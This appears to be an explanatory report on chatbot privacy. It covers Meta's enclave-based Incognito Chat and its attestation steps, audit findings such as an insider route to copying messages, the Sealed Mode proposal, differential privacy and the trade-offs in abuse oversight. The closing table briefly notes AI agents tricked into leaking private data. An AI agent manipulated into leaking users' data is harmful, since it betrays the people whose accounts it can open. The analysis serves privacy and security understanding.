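Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app on 13 May 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) describes conversations that "even Meta can't see" and that disappear by default. The feature accepts only text.

WhatsApp already encrypted messages between people end to end, but questions to Meta AI had reached Meta in readable form because a chatbot model is too large to run on a phone. For Incognito Chat, Meta moved the receiving end of the encryption into a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is an isolated part of a server whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operating system and administrators can't read it.

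Suppose the man with the trembling hand asks his question in Incognito Chat. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes roughly these steps:

1. His phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying him.
2. The phone connects through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees his internet address but not his question, and Meta's servers see the encrypted request but not his address.
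3. The server's processor produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running. It includes a fingerprint of the software and a random number that the phone has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old statement.
4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to the chipmaker AMD and that the fingerprint appears in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. If either check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.
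5. The phone encrypts the question with a key that only it and the enclave hold. Inside the enclave, software decrypts the question, the model writes an answer and other programs check it for dangerous content.
6. The enclave encrypts the answer, sends it back and erases the exchange from its memory without writing anything to disk.

If the man asks a follow-up question, his phone has to send the whole conversation again, because the server has kept nothing. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session, according to Quartz (2026).

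### What users still have to trust

The man no longer depends on Meta's staff choosing not to read his question, but he depends on the hardware and software working as Meta describes. AMD and Nvidia, which makes the processors that run the model, have to keep their signing keys safe and their chips free of serious flaws. The relay's operator must not share its records with Meta, because together they could connect his address to his request. Meta also writes the WhatsApp app that makes all these checks, so he has to trust Meta to have written it honestly.

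The hardware's protections have gaps. Meta acknowledges that the Nvidia processors don't encrypt their memory, or the links between processors when a model runs on several of them. The company relies on such fast connections being hard to tap. AMD doesn't promise protection against some attacks that infer secrets from how a program uses the processor. An attacker who wanted one person's question would still have to get past the anonymous routing to find the right server, so these weaknesses are a greater concern with a government or a determined insider than with a curious employee.

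Software is the likelier source of trouble. The security company Trail of Bits examined the system for 12 weeks, and its report *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. One was that the enclave loaded some settings after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint. According to the company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a malicious insider could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the attestation. Another was that attestations originally contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have replayed its attestation from a fake server indefinitely.

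Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly addressed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all minor. NCC Group (2025) spent another 115 person-days reviewing the message-summarization service, the system's first use. Both audits took place before Meta extended the system to whole conversations.

Other services may do less well. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) tested Venice, an AI service that also processes encrypted prompts in enclaves, and found that its gateway assembled part of its code each time it started instead of running a fixed program with a known fingerprint. The attestation was genuine, but it couldn't show exactly which code had handled the prompt.

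Meta lets researchers inspect the system's programs but keeps the model and its standing instructions private. This secrecy matters most for web search. If the model needs current information, it writes a search query, which leaves the enclave as readable text and passes through Meta's servers to a search company. Each query can have up to 100 characters, and the model can send up to five per question. Meta doesn't link queries to the user's identity, shows users what it sent and lets them turn search off. But a query such as "left hand tremor neurologist Stornoway" fits within the limit and could narrow the user's identity to a few people. The private instructions help determine how much detail the model puts in a query, and outsiders can judge those instructions only by the queries they see.

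Running the model on the user's device would avoid most of these risks, and Knodel and colleagues recommend it for encrypted messages wherever possible. But the models that fit on a phone are much less capable, which is why Meta built the enclaves.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis published the Sealed Mode proposal in March 2026, two months before Meta's announcement. The proposal would give a chatbot a clearly labelled place for the most sensitive conversations, starting with health. The provider would keep these conversations out of training, advertising and the chatbot's general memory, delete them quickly, never pick them at random for staff to read, and use encryption and secure hardware as far as practical.

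Christakis and Swire conclude that Incognito Chat largely fits this design. Meta's documents don't discuss advertising, but the company can't base ads on text it can't read. Meta is stricter than the proposal on memory, because Incognito Chat keeps nothing. Christakis would let users create, view and delete a health profile that lists, for example, their medications and allergies. A chatbot with this profile would give someone with a chronic illness safer answers than one that starts from nothing each time. But the profile would also be a lasting record that others might demand or steal, unless only the user's device could unlock it.

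Christakis doesn't prescribe one technical design for Sealed Mode, so it could also consist largely of company rules. He therefore wants independent checks, through technical standards or a regulator's certificate. Without them, a provider could call an ordinary temporary chat "Sealed Mode".

The People-First Chatbot Act would make it harder to advertise a chat mode that the provider can't read, because its ban on calling chats confidential has no exception for such modes. The rule suits ordinary chatbots, which feel more private than they are, but it could stop Meta from telling users that Incognito Chat is more private.

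### Differential privacy

Meta can't train on Incognito Chat conversations. A provider that wants to train on chats can instead use differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much the model learns from each person.

Imagine training a model on a large set of chats, then training another on the same set without one woman's chats. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could lead to many different models. A training method is differentially private if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible models:

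P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

M is the training method, and S could be all the models that would reveal the woman's address. The inequality must also hold with the datasets swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and smaller values give more protection. Delta (δ) is a tiny extra allowance, which developers usually set far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

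If ε is 1 and δ is 0, e^ε is about 2.72, so training on the woman's chats can't make any outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely. If a model trained without them had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing her address, perhaps because it appears on an old web page, training on her chats could raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. Because of the same limit, someone who starts out 50% sure that the provider used her chats can become at most about 73% sure by studying the model (2.72 ÷ 3.72).

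A larger epsilon can protect a long secret. With ε at 8, the factor is about 3,000. A model that has never seen the woman's nine-digit identity number has about a one in a billion chance of producing it, so training on her chats could raise that chance to at most about three in a million. But the same setting gives no useful guarantee for a fact a stranger could guess one time in ten, such as whether she smokes.

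Developers usually achieve differential privacy by altering each training step. The software separately calculates how each example would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed size and adds the changes together. It then adds enough random noise to hide any single example's contribution. More noise lowers epsilon but also hides some of what the model is supposed to learn.

An advertised epsilon means little unless the provider specifies what it covers. A limit on each message is much weaker than the same limit on everything one user has written. If a provider protects each message with ε = 1 and the man mentions his tremor in ten messages, the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000. To protect him as a user, the provider has to limit the combined effect of all his messages, usually by adding more noise or training on fewer messages from each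 person. Google does this on a small scale for its Gboard phone keyboard, where the limit on next-word models covers everything from one device. Even a limit on all his messages doesn't protect him if his wife and sister both ask the chatbot about his tremor.

Models lose a lot of accuracy when developers use the method for all of their training. Google did this with VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model released in September 2025. The guarantee had an ε of no more than 2, but it covered sequences of 1,024 tokens, not all of a person's data. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with 50-token passages from the training data. But it judged the model to be only about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, which no leading provider would accept for its main chatbot.

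Differential privacy reduces accuracy less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because the model has already learned most of its skills from other text. In 2021, Da Yu and colleagues used it to fine-tune an existing language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 87.8% of the time with ε at 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy. The result is encouraging for providers that use chats mainly for fine-tuning, but the task was much simpler than conversation and the guarantee covered only single examples.

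Differential privacy also doesn't protect the chats themselves. The provider still has to collect them for training, and staff or thieves can read them in the meantime.

### Abuse, legal duties, cost and lost history

A provider that can't read conversations can't warn anyone about them. If Darren Zhou had described his plans in Incognito Chat, Meta would not have known to contact the FBI. Meta instead runs safety classifiers inside the enclave, where they can block a dangerous answer without anyone at the company finding out. The model can still direct a suicidal user to a helpline. Christakis and Swire accept that these safeguards will miss ambiguous requests, harmful intentions presented as fiction, and manipulation that builds up over many messages. Ordinary chatbots miss these too, but their providers can study the failures afterwards, while Meta can do so only if a user reports the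 conversation.

Christakis would keep more oversight in Sealed Mode. The health area would refuse unrelated requests, and a conversation that showed signs of severe danger could go to a human reviewer under documented rules. This might have caught a threat like Zhou's, but a classifier's mistake could also expose someone's medical history. A provider that sends dangerous chats to human reviewers can't promise that nobody will ever read a user's chats.

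Swire and two co-authors argue that the police have more evidence than ever from other sources, such as location records, phone data and online backups. This is a good reply when investigators already have a suspect, but a weaker one when the chatbot conversation is what would have led them to the suspect. Access to conversations doesn't guarantee a warning, though. OpenAI could read the conversations connected to the Tumbler Ridge killings and didn't report them.

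Unreadable chats would also change who can win a lawsuit over harm caused by a chatbot. Plaintiffs often argue that the provider knew, or should have known, about the danger. Christakis and Swire expect actual knowledge to become harder to prove, so courts would have to look at how the company designed its classifiers and trained its model to refuse requests. Incognito chats disappear when the user closes them, so a bereaved family might not have a transcript.

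A government could respond by requiring providers to keep chats readable, or by ordering Meta to record them secretly. Secret recording would be difficult because phones won't connect to software that isn't in the public log. Meta would have to add a fingerprint of the altered version to the log, and researchers who inspect the programs might notice the change. On Instagram, however, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for direct messages on 8 May 2026, saying that few people had used it.

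Cost is a more practical objection. Because Meta's enclave keeps nothing between questions, it has to reprocess the whole conversation each time. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, the model reads about 42,000 tokens over 20 exchanges, compared with about 4,000 if the server saved its earlier work. Reading text takes much less computation than writing it, so the total cost rises by far less than a factor of ten. But long conversations and uploaded documents would be expensive, and providers also have to pay for secure hardware and regular audits.

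Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Apple and Meta can spread these costs across other profitable businesses, but a company that depends on its chatbot may find them harder to absorb. Some chatbot companies are at least studying the approach. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for protecting both customers' data and the company's own model.

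Without stored conversations, users can't return to old chats, and the chatbot can't learn their preferences. This hardly matters for a single question about a tremor, but it could make the private option less useful for someone managing an illness over several years. Saving conversations on the user's phone would restore the history without giving the provider a copy, but police or an employer's lawyers could then get them from the phone, as they already do with ordinary chats.

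### Which failures each measure addresses

The table compares the measures with the causes of privacy failure, on the assumption that each measure works as intended and covers all of a user's chats. Sealed Mode isn't in the table because its effect would depend on how a provider built it. If it used enclaves and stored no profile, it would resemble a chat the provider can't read. If it relied on company rules, it would be closer to a short retention cap with tighter limits on staff.

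| Cause | Retention cap | Zero-retention contract | Chat the provider can't read | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach or software fault at the provider | Exposes fewer chats | Exposes only chats in progress | Prevents most exposure | No effect |
| Human reviewers | Less time to read chats | Little left to read | Prevented unless the user reports a chat | No effect |
| Referral to the police | Little effect, because scanning is immediate | Reduced, but scanning can continue | Prevented unless the user reports a chat | No effect |
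| Lawsuits and government demands to the provider | Removes old chats, unless a court orders their preservation | Removes almost all of them | Removes almost all of them | No effect |
| Searches of the user's own device | No effect | No effect | Prevented only if the chat also disappears from the device | No effect |
| Advertising based on chats | Limits it to recent chats | Limits it to the current chat | Prevented, apart from any use of web searches | No effect on stored chats |
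| Memorization of chats | Only if deletion comes before training | Prevented | Prevented | Limited, by an amount that depends on epsilon and what it covers |
| Chats the user shares publicly | Little effect | No effect | No effect if the user copies the text | No effect |
| Inferring facts about strangers | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Agents tricked into leaking private data | No effect on the accounts they can open | No effect on the accounts they can open | No effect on the accounts they can open | No effect |
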